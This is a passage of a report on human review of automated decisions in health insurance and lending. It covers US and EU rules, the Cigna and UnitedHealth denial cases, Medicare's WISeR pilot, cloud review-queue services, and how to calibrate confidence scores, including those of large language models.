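The warehouse manager's protection also depends on who pays his claims. Many large employers pay claims themselves and hire an insurance company only to run the plan. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance law and, in KFF's view, would probably override state AI rules on claims review too. Most American workers with coverage through an employer are in such plans. The manager and his neighbour may have cards from the same insurance company, but only the neighbour has a right to a clinician's decision under California law.

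ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what this means when a plan uses AI. Its rules do require a plan to consult a suitably trained health professional on an appeal that depends on medical judgment, so a patient may have to appeal before any clinician reviews the claim. The patient can also take some denials to a reviewer outside the plan. The department has acted against automation in at least one case, alleging that a large plan administrator denied claims in bulk without judging medical necessity case by case. The administrator settled and paid into a fund for the patients.

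Federal rules also govern Medicare, including Medicare Advantage. Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, is subject to a mix of federal and state rules. The federal rules require a person with appropriate expertise to make any denial by a Medicaid managed care plan, but they don't mention AI. California's law applies to these plans only as far as federal approval and funding allow, and Washington's legislature has said it intends to include them as soon as feasible.

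State laws may not last, because the Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection in place. KFF notes that the effect on rules for coverage decisions is uncertain. A self-insured employer that wants clinicians to decide coverage denials for its staff should write that into its contract with the administrator.

### A signature in 1.2 seconds

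In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, used a system called PxDx to check the treatment on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial, and could sign a batch at once without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 25,000 hours.

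Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients might still receive the bill. On 30 October 2026, patients asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million members for their lawsuit, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

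On paper, a licensed doctor made each PxDx denial, as the newer laws require. But PxDx needed only a table of codes, not AI, so whether a law covers such a system depends on the statute's wording. California's rule applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool", and Georgia's also extends to other software tools. Iowa's limit applies to an "artificial intelligence-based" algorithm or system, which may not include a lookup table, although its rules on the reviewer apply whatever software the insurer uses. Insurers should check each state's definition before excluding older automation from human review as "not AI".

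The Cigna case also suggests an easy check, which is to have the queue record when a reviewer opens a case, which documents they open and when they decide. An auditor can then find denials where the reviewer could not have read the file, although the log cannot prove that a slow review was careful.

### The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over AI denials concerns nH Predict, which forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it using records of about six million patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer stopped paying for rehabilitation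 after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides planning and does not make coverage decisions.

The "90% error rate" that many news stories and social media posts attribute to the algorithm comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would not have been re-examined.

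The 90% is therefore the reversal rate for a tiny, self-selected group. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the figure too high for denials as a whole. But many patients don't appeal because they are too ill or too confused by the process, and their cases may be just as good. Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error, since an insurer may reverse a denial after the doctor sends new records, or because conceding is cheaper than arguing. Software and staff also both contributed to the original denials, so the figure could not show how many of the mistakes were the algorithm's even if every patient had appealed.

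Better evidence comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG). In June 2024, the 19 organisations in the review denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. By the insurers' own later decisions, at least 17% of all the denials were therefore wrong or premature. The rate among the 82% that were not appealed is unknown.

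NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. These decisions concerned admission, whereas the lawsuit concerns how long care continues, and the inspector general's summary does not attribute them to AI. Still, the insurers overturned 97% of NaviHealth's denials that were appealed.

An insurer can estimate its real error rate by giving the files from a random sample of unappealed denials to clinicians who have not seen the first decision. A sample of 200 files would be ten times as large as the 20 appeals in the example above, and would not depend on who chose to appeal.

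The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, reviewers had the formal power to override the algorithm but a strong reason not to, much like the advisers in Poland's employment offices.

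In February 2025 the judge allowed the breach-of-contract claim against UnitedHealth to proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also obtained documents on the company's oversight of AI, but not on employee incentives. By autumn 2026 the case was moving towards a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action. No court has ruled on whether the denials were wrong.

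### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used to require prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 CMS began testing it more widely under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, spinal steroid injections and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. In each state, one technology company handles the requests. A doctor may skip the request, but the company then examines the claim before Medicare pays.

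CMS requires licensed clinicians, not AI, to make any recommendation against paying, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* explains that the contractors that employ or hire those clinicians receive a share of "averted expenditures", so a clinician who overrides the software in a patient's favour may cost the company money. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) adds that the incentives also reward speed and efficiency for providers, and these rewards reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it.

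Early reports describe long waits. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that in February Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours for a quarterly spinal injection he had been getting for years. He learned on arrival that he needed approval first, and had to make the trip again. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, relying on a Washington Post investigation, reports that the contractor in Texas approved about 62% of requests at the first attempt. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that answers took two weeks, although the model allows 72 hours.

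Government records support the complaints about delay. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, CMS wrote to at least four of the six contractors about slow responses, technical failures and poor communication, demanding information or corrective action plans.

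Patients in the six states are also getting less of the targeted care. Neprash and Barnett compared these states with the rest of the country in a research letter published in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Their comparison also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of prior authorization, because all six states introduced both together. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped requesting authorization.

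CMS says that clinicians make the decisions, while critics allege automation bias. Neither claim can be tested without knowing how often clinicians reject the software's suggestion to refuse payment, and that figure is missing.

Congress has come close to stopping the WISeR pilot. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that WISeR counts as a rule that Congress can overturn by a special resolution. The Senate rejected such a resolution on 16 July by 50 votes to 46, along party lines, according to Common Dreams' *'Their Goal Is to Destroy Medicare'*. A House committee had voted in June to deny the programme funds, but that vote did not change the law. WISeR was still operating in November 2026.

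### Software that advises clinicians

An insurer's model affects who pays. Software at the bedside affects the treatment itself, and in the United States the first thing to settle is whether it is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

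- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose the warehouse manager is still in hospital, and a program suggests a lower dose of a blood thinner because a test shows that his kidneys work poorly. If the program displays the test result and the relevant passage of the guideline, his doctor can check the suggestion in a minute, and the program can stay outside FDA regulation. A program that finds the fracture on his X-ray is a medical device, however clearly it displays the reasons for its result, because it analyses an image. An app that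 gives treatment advice directly to him does not qualify for this exemption either, because he is not a health professional.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer clinicians several options, and treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that the software was a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. More products can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review.

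This makes the fourth condition more important. The FDA recommends that, to meet it, the software or its labelling explain in plain language which patients it is for, what data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations, how well it performed in testing and what it may have missed in a particular case. Even well-explained software can fail the condition if the decision is urgent. A doctor who receives an alarm that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no time to study the reasons for it, so the FDA treats such alarms as devices.

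Independent review matters because it replaces the regulator's check. The FDA does not examine the accuracy of exempt software before sale, on the reasoning that a professional can catch a bad recommendation. As with credit decisions under the GDPR, the law removes a safeguard for this reason, with no measurement of whether people actually catch errors.

It is also hard to say what counts as the basis of a large neural network's recommendation. The software may list the inputs that most influenced the recommendation, and a language model can write a fluent rationale, but neither necessarily describes how the system reached its answer. A doctor can check a potassium result or a guideline directly. A hospital should therefore prefer software that links each recommendation to records the doctor can open. It should also test the software on its own patients whatever the software's legal status,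 because exempt software may not have been tested by anyone else.

Whether a clinician must review each output depends on the intended use the FDA authorised, not on device status alone. Many image-reading tools are authorised only as an aid, so a hospital that lets one replace the radiologist is using it outside its authorisation. By contrast, in 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist interpreting them. A device may also change after purchase, because manufacturers can agree some future updates with the FDA in advance.

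States add their own limits on professional practice, and these differ. Silverboard and colleagues report that Maine forbids licensed mental health professionals to use AI to make treatment decisions, while Utah is running a pilot in which AI autonomously renews certain routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A hospital group with clinics in both states could not apply one policy on clinician review everywhere without giving up the autonomous renewals Utah permits.

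### The European date for medical devices

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, eight months after they apply to credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the lending rules, also set this date. The rules cover AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. The oversight duties and the exemption for systems already in service are the same as for credit models.

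Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the same list as credit scoring, so the duties for it start earlier, on 2 December 2027. A hospital may therefore have to appoint trained overseers for its triage software months before it has to for its scanner software. Until then, existing EU medical device rules continue to apply to the scanner software, and to the triage software if it qualifies as a device.

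## Choosing cloud services for the loop

Once a bank or hospital has worked out which decisions need a person, it needs software to hold those cases, show them to a reviewer and store the answers. Until recently it could rent all of this as a single service from Amazon or Google. Both companies have stopped taking new customers for such services, so an organisation starting now has to assemble the loop from separate tools or buy it from a specialist firm.

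### The parts of a loop in Amazon's A2I

Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) still shows what any replacement has to do. AWS's *Core Components of Amazon A2I* describes its main parts as conditions that send a case to review, a team of reviewers, a template for their screen and a place to store the results. A2I connects directly to Textract, which reads scanned forms, and Rekognition, which checks images for unsafe content. For any other model, such as one that scores loan applicants, the organization using it has to write code that compares the score with the threshold and starts the review.

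When Textract processes a mortgage applicant's scanned page, it returns two confidence scores of up to 100 for each field it finds, such as her name, gross monthly pay or mailing address. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* calls them identification confidence, that it found a label and its value, and qualification confidence, that it read the text correctly.

The bank copies its review conditions from the examples in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract*. A person checks the name or the pay if its identification score is below 60 and its qualification score is below 85. A person also checks any page on which Textract finds no mailing address. On this page, Textract misread the pay of $6,100 as $8,100.

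| Field | Identification score | Qualification score | Does a person check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 55 | 80 | Yes, both scores are below the limits |
| Gross pay | 97 | 58 | No, only the qualification score is below its limit |
| Mailing address | Not found | None | Yes, the field is missing |

A reviewer opens this page but is asked to check only the name and the address. The inflated pay figure goes to the credit model because Textract's identification score for the box was high, even though its qualification score for the digits was low. To prevent this, the bank can add a condition that sends any pay figure with a qualification score below 85 to review, whatever its identification score. AWS's examples also differ on fields with several words. In one, every word must score below the limit to trigger review, while in another, a single word is enough. The bank should therefore test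 its conditions on pages with known scores before relying on them.

Review conditions based on confidence scores cannot catch errors that Textract scores highly, so A2I can also send a random percentage of forms to review. In one AWS example, reviewers get every pay date with both scores below 60 and, according to the description, 5% of those with both scores above 90. But the code beneath it samples fields with an identification score below 90, so a bank that copied it would never audit fields with identification scores of 90 or higher. Even a corrected version would not send fields with scores between 60 and 90 to review.

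Each workflow has one team of reviewers, who log in to a web portal. They get no email when an A2I task arrives, according to AWS's *Tutorial*, and a task fails if nobody picks it up within a set time. An insurer in Washington has one day to answer an urgent electronic request, so it could not rely on its clinicians to check the portal in time. Its own program would have to alert them and treat the request as still undecided if the task failed.

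The standard screen in AWS's template shows the page next to the values that Textract read and asks the reviewer to correct any that do not match. The reviewer may see "$8,100" before reading the form, which encourages automation bias. For important fields, the bank can write a template that leaves the value out, have the reviewer type the figure and let software compare it with Textract's. This takes longer, but confirming Textract's value then takes as much effort as correcting it, which removes the incentive that discouraged corrections in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

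A2I lets the bank choose how many people review each case but does not merge their answers, according to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, so the bank needs its own rule for disagreements. With one officer per case, review removes a net 159 of the invented lender's errors. If three officers reviewed each case independently and the majority decided, they would correct about 233 errors and overturn about 8 right outputs. The net gain would be 225, for three times the work. If two officers reviewed each case and changed the output only when both agreed, the net gain would fall to about 127. The actual gain from three officers would be smaller, because people who see the same misread figure and the same recommendation tend to make the same mistake.

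A2I saves the result as a file in the bank's own AWS storage. According to AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data*, the file for a scanned form contains Textract's full response, each condition and whether the form met it, the reviewer's answer and identity, and the seconds of active work. In AWS's sample, a reviewer accepted a task at 18:59:15 and submitted it at 18:59:58, after 40.5 seconds of work. The bank could use these times to spot approvals as fast as those at Cigna. The file includes a reason for the override only if the screen asks for one. For the bank's own credit model, the file contains only the answer, the reviewer's details and whatever the bank's program sent, so the program must also send the score and the model's version. It must also hold the application until the answer arrives.

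### What Google and Amazon have withdrawn

Google ended human review in Document AI, its service for extracting data from documents, on 16 January 2025. The feature had let a customer's own staff or an outside workforce check and correct extracted values. Google Cloud's *Document AI deprecations* shows that customers had a year's notice. Google gave no reason in the notice and advised customers to work with a certified partner such as Devoteam, Searce or Quantiphi.

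A customer wrote in *Document AI*, a post on Google's community forum, that they could not tell how much of their review process would stop working after the withdrawal. Their program sent documents with missing or low-confidence fields to an internal team, then processed the corrected documents as if the software had read them.

Document AI remains available, but as of January 2026 Google Cloud still listed human review among its discontinued features. A bank on Google's platform can use Document AI to read its forms, but must build the review queue itself or hire a partner to build it.

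Amazon's withdrawal affects more of the loop. On 30 June 2026 it announced that several services would stop taking new customers on 30 July. Besides A2I, they included Clarify, which measures bias and explains predictions; Ground Truth, for labelling training data; Model Monitor, which checks whether a model in use is getting worse; and Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online workers. AWS said it decided to close A2I "after careful consideration" but gave no reason. It publishes replacement guidance for Clarify and Model Monitor. The IT company Classmethod lists no recommended replacement for A2I, Ground Truth or Mechanical Turk in *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026).

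AWS told existing customers of all five services that they could continue "as normal". For Mechanical Turk, that assurance lasted two months. PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) reports that on 25 August Amazon announced it would close the marketplace on 30 September, with no explanation beyond "following an assessment". Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that the closure also removed crowd workers from A2I and Ground Truth. Customers had five weeks' notice, whereas AWS's *Services in Sunset* typically lists end dates a year after the announcement.

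### Four ways to run a loop now

The bank answers to the applicant whichever option it chooses, but the options differ in who runs each part.

| Option | Queue | Reviewers | Records | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A2I (existing customers only) | AWS runs it | The bank's staff or a vendor's | Files in the bank's AWS storage | AWS repairs the service; the bank handles expired tasks and faulty conditions |
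| Build a queue from workflow tools | The bank builds and runs it | The bank's staff or a vendor's | Whatever the bank's program saves | The bank handles everything except outages of the tools |
| Content Understanding with Copilot Studio | Microsoft runs the workflow, which the bank designs | People the bank names | The bank must arrange to save each response | Microsoft repairs the services; the bank handles unanswered requests |
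| Buy from a specialist vendor | The vendor runs it | The vendor's staff or the bank's | The vendor may hold them, depending on the contract | The contract divides them |

**Keeping A2I** is the least work for a bank that already uses it. A2I is in "maintenance", which AWS defines as operating and supporting a service without adding functions. But the bank sets up its own reviewers for A2I in the Ground Truth part of the AWS console, so its loop depends on two services that AWS no longer develops. The bank should also plan for a shutdown with only a few weeks' notice, as happened with Mechanical Turk. Its past results are safe in its own storage, but it should keep copies of its review conditions and screen templates outside A2I and know how to rebuild the queue.

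**Building a queue** follows the approach that AWS recommends for its other withdrawn services. In *Clarify availability change*, AWS recommends replacing the service with code that customers run in their own accounts, including their own calculations of the bias measures. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, it recommends the same approach for monitoring, using message queues, scheduled programs, email alerts and dashboards. Neither document covers a queue for human reviewers, but AWS Step Functions, which runs the steps of a process in order, is a suitable tool for building one. AWS (2019) described how a Step Functions workflow can pause for human review and resume when another program returns a token that identifies the waiting case.

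For the caterer's loan, the workflow would find the score below the threshold, put the case and its token in a queue, and pause. It would send the letter only after the bank's program returned the token with the credit officer's answer. In a similar example from AWS, an administrator gets an email about a change to access permissions, and the process waits until they approve or deny it.

The advantage over A2I is that the workflow itself holds the decision. But the bank has to write the reviewer's screen, distribute cases, time the reviews and decide what happens if a reviewer never answers. It also has to check the settings in any code it copies. One of AWS's monitoring samples sends an alert when accuracy falls below 80%. The invented lender's model is right 94% of the time, so its errors would have to rise from 600 to more than 2,000 a month before the sample sent an alert.

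**Microsoft's Content Understanding**, generally available since its November 2025 version, extracts fields from documents. If the customer turns on the setting, it also gives each value a confidence score from 0 to 1 and marks where in the document the value came from. Reviewers can then go straight to the right line, which is part of the evidence Lonkar recommends. A bank moving from Textract, which scores from 0 to 100, must convert its thresholds, because a limit of 80 in Content Understanding would send every field to review. It should also test the new limits on its own forms, since the two services' scores may not mean the same thing even after conversion.

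Content Understanding does not supply a queue for reviewers, so a bank could use the "request for information" feature in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents and automated workflows. The workflow pauses, emails a form to the people the bank has chosen, and continues with their answers. Microsoft's examples include a loan application that waits for a compliance officer to supply income verification and an insurance claim that waits for a damage assessment. Microsoft announced the feature as a preview, so a bank should check its current status before using it for live decisions.

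If a bank sends one request to several reviewers, the workflow uses the first response. This covers for absent reviewers but lets the quickest one decide, so a bank that wants two independent opinions would have to send separate requests. Email also works better for small caseloads. The hypothetical lender's 1,500 cases a month would mean about 70 requests each working day, and the lender would have to build its own record of overdue requests.

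**A specialist vendor** may supply the software, the reviewers or both, and Google's suggested partners can build a review system for a customer. A bank without developers may have no better choice. Before signing, the bank should make sure it can export every original output, score, answer and review time in a usable format. Without these records, it cannot measure the capture rate or correction rate, or easily change vendor. The contract should also state how much notice the vendor must give before closing the service and who tells the bank when cases are stuck.

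Cloud companies now also sell another kind of control, in which managers define in advance what an AI agent may do. Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* reports that Marc Brooker, an AWS vice-president, described this in December 2026 as people "on the loop". It can limit the damage an agent does, but nobody looks at the caterer's file, so it would not meet the UK's draft test of human involvement.

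### Who the reviewers are and what they may see

At launch, A2I let customers send reviews to their own staff, to vendors that AWS had screened, or to more than 500,000 independent contractors on Mechanical Turk, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) for human reviews of machine learning predictions* (2020). The contractors were never suitable for loan files or medical records, because AWS told customers not to share confidential, personal or health information with them. A2I tasks sent to them failed unless the customer declared the data free of personal information. That declaration alone was not a safeguard, since AWS's sample output file includes it for a form whose mailing address is under review.

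Some insurers nevertheless relied on Mechanical Turk and are looking for replacements, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). TechRadar also cites a 2023 study by Swiss researchers that found as many as 46% of crowd workers had used AI for their tasks. An insurer that hires an anonymous crowd elsewhere may therefore pay for human review but receive answers generated by another AI model.

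Vendors can handle confidential data, but the protection depends on the contract. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs* sets out what it requires of the review companies on its marketplace:

- an annual SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of their security and confidentiality controls;
- non-disclosure agreements with their employees;
- software that blocks copying and downloading, and a ban on remote access to customers' data;
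- controls on who enters the site where reviewers work;
- notice of any actual or suspected breach to AWS and the customer within 24 hours.

During the pandemic, some vendors let staff work from home, where these controls might not apply, although AWS required the customer's explicit consent before vendors processed its data there. A bank that hires a vendor directly would need to write similar terms into its contract and ask about remote work. Before sharing patient records, an American hospital must also sign a contract that binds the vendor to federal health privacy rules.

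A vendor may store data in one region and have people review it in another. Google's own review workforce, which no longer takes customers, worked from India. Google Cloud offered to store the data in the US or the EU but did not limit where people could access it. It was planning a team in Poland for customers who needed the data to stay in the EU while in use, but that team was not available. A European bank should ask a vendor where its reviewers work as well as where its servers are, because EU rules on sending personal data abroad can apply when someone outside the EU opens the file.

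Employees are the easiest reviewers to give authority to, and the bank already controls their access to its files. That access still needs limits, since a credit officer does not need to see every applicant's documents. A2I links each answer from a bank's own staff to the employee's login, and any service that replaces it should do the same.

The choice also depends on the task. A vendor's clerk can check whether a form reads $6,100 or $8,100, but a person who refuses a loan also needs the authority to approve it, and under California law only a licensed professional can deny treatment as medically unnecessary. A lender can therefore send doubtful fields to a vendor and keep decisions with its own officers. It can also crop the image to the area around the doubtful figure so that the clerk doesn't see the applicant's name or account number.

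## Deciding which cases go to the queue and measuring the result

Whichever service runs the queue, the lender or hospital has to decide which cases go into it. It then has to find out how many errors bypass the queue and how many the reviewers miss. Neither number turns up in daily work, because unnoticed errors aren't recorded.

### Four ways to select cases

Most review loops select cases with low confidence scores. In Microsoft's example, an invoice goes to manual review if the score for its total is under 0.80. Microsoft also suggests a higher threshold for a contract's end date than for a comments field. Some breast screening programmes similarly use an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. This method takes little extra work because the system produces the score along with the output, but it misses wrong outputs that have high confidence scores.

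Fixed rules send cases to review regardless of their score. California's insurers must have a clinician decide every denial made on medical grounds, and a lender could send every loan above $50,000 to an officer. All the errors in the cases a rule covers reach a reviewer, but the workload depends on how many of those cases arrive, even if there are too few reviewers to handle them.

Selecting unusual inputs is harder, because the software has to recognise them. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Singaporean bank OCBC, proposes a method for financial documents. The software lays a grid of 32 by 32 squares over each page, marks the squares that contain text and looks for past pages with a similar pattern. If it finds none, it cannot check whether a value sits where that field usually appears, so the page tends to go to a person. After a few documents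 with the same layout, the software treats that layout as familiar.

Random sampling picks cases regardless of their score, size or layout. It finds few errors per hour of review, but it is the only one of these methods that shows how often unreviewed outputs are wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that checking mostly low-confidence outputs can under-represent errors in high-confidence ones.

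The table applies the four methods to the invented lender, at 12 minutes a case. The methods in the last three rows select from the 8,500 cases that score 0.80 or above. All the figures are invented, including those for unfamiliar layouts.

| Selection | Cases a month | Model errors among them | Review hours | Hours per error seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.80 | 1,500 | 360 | 300 | 0.8 |
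| Every refusal | 2,400 | 68 | 480 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar document layout | 200 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 5% random sample | 425 | 12 | 85 | 7 |

A lender can combine these methods, but it should record which one sent each case to review. If it mixes the random sample with files that officers picked for looking odd, it can no longer use the sample to estimate the error rate.

### Testing whether the scores are calibrated

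If the model's scores are calibrated, 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that testing this takes only a score and a verdict of right or wrong for each output. The lender takes outputs from the whole range of scores and has people work out the right answer for each. It then sorts the outputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that were right.

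| Score | Cases | Average score | Share right | Score compared with share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 6,500 | 0.99 | 98% | 1 point too high |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 0.89 | 94.5% | 5.5 points too low |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 1,200 | 0.72 | 79% | 7 points too low |
| Below 0.60 | 300 | 0.52 | 64% | 12 points too low |

Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives the expected calibration error:

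0.65 × 1 + 0.20 × 5.5 + 0.12 × 7 + 0.03 × 12 = 2.95 points.

This average changes with the choice of bins. It can also mislead, because it is close to zero for a model that gives every case the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. If the lender's model scored every application 0.94, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't help choose which cases to review.

The bins themselves are more helpful for setting the threshold. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 would add 2,000 cases and 400 hours of work, and increase the capture rate from 60% to 78%. But only 110 of the added outputs are wrong. At their usual rates, the officers would correct 66 of these and overturn about 95 right ones, leaving the lender with more errors than before. Until its officers improve, the lender should not review bins where fewer than about one in 13 outputs is wrong, unless the law or the sums at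 stake require it.

A model whose scores are too low can send too many cases to review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects in photographs of industrial surfaces and sends every case with a score below 0.90 to a person. In a test on 270 images, 237 went to review, and the system had misclassified two of them. Both had scores below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews.

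The developers could see that only after the test, and a threshold that fits one set of images may fail on another. Lonkar therefore recommends choosing the threshold on one set of checked documents and testing it once on another. The lender should also report both the share of cases it accepts automatically and the error rate for those cases, since a system could avoid errors by accepting only its ten easiest cases a month.

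### What AUROC measures

For routing, wrong outputs need lower scores than right ones, even if the scores are too high or too low overall. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right output scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented lender's model has an AUROC of about 0.78, if a pair from the same bin counts as half.

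AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same after a serious change. Suppose an update compressed all the lender's scores into the range from 0.90 to 1 without changing their order. The AUROC would still be 0.78, but no cases would fall below the 0.80 threshold, so none would go to review.

In August 2026 Microsoft updated the confidence scores in Content Understanding, its document-reading service. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) reports that in the company's tests the new method raised AUROC by about 9% with GPT-4.1 and 14% with GPT-5.2. A 14% rise would take an AUROC of 0.70, for example, to 0.80. A bank using the service can expect a better-ordered queue, but its old thresholds may no longer fit. Microsoft recommends setting thresholds field by field and recalibrating them after every change of model. It also advises against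 GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano where confidence matters, because their scores were significantly worse. A bank that switched to one of them to save money could weaken its review loop even if it changed nothing about the queue.

Microsoft's *From Sync APIs to support for the GPT-5 model series* (2026) describes a preview feature that also scores how the service splits a package into separate documents and classifies them. With these scores, a lender could have someone check a doubtful split before the software reads an income figure from the wrong document.

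### How well large language models predict their own errors

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a large language model is to ask for one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models that are now at least a generation old. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

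Newer models can still be far too confident on very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated as at least 50% likely to be within its reach. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and its success rate was 10.3%. Loan files are much easier than open conjectures, but if the same pattern holds, the model's confidence score will be most inflated on the files that most need an officer's review.

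The same threshold can also send very different shares of answers to reviewers, depending on the model. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about satellite data and found AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 89% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Opus 5.5 did so for only 2% of its answers, all of which were right. With a threshold of 0.90, reviewers would have received 11% of Gemini's answers and 98% of Opus's. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to guess who wrote a text. The Claude models were again underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time.

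A newer model does not necessarily give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, so a wrong answer given at 0.9 confidence scores 0.81, and one given at 0.6 scores 0.36. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models in the test, did worst by a wide margin. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence on each four-option question.

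*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to a lender's work, in which six models answered 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. When GPT-5.6 had only the relevant files, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, 21 of which were wrong. A threshold of 0.80 would have sent none of these answers to a person. When the relevant files were mixed with others, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. That share falls to about half under a revised marking scheme, which is still worse than the 40% of errors that bypass the queue at the invented lender.

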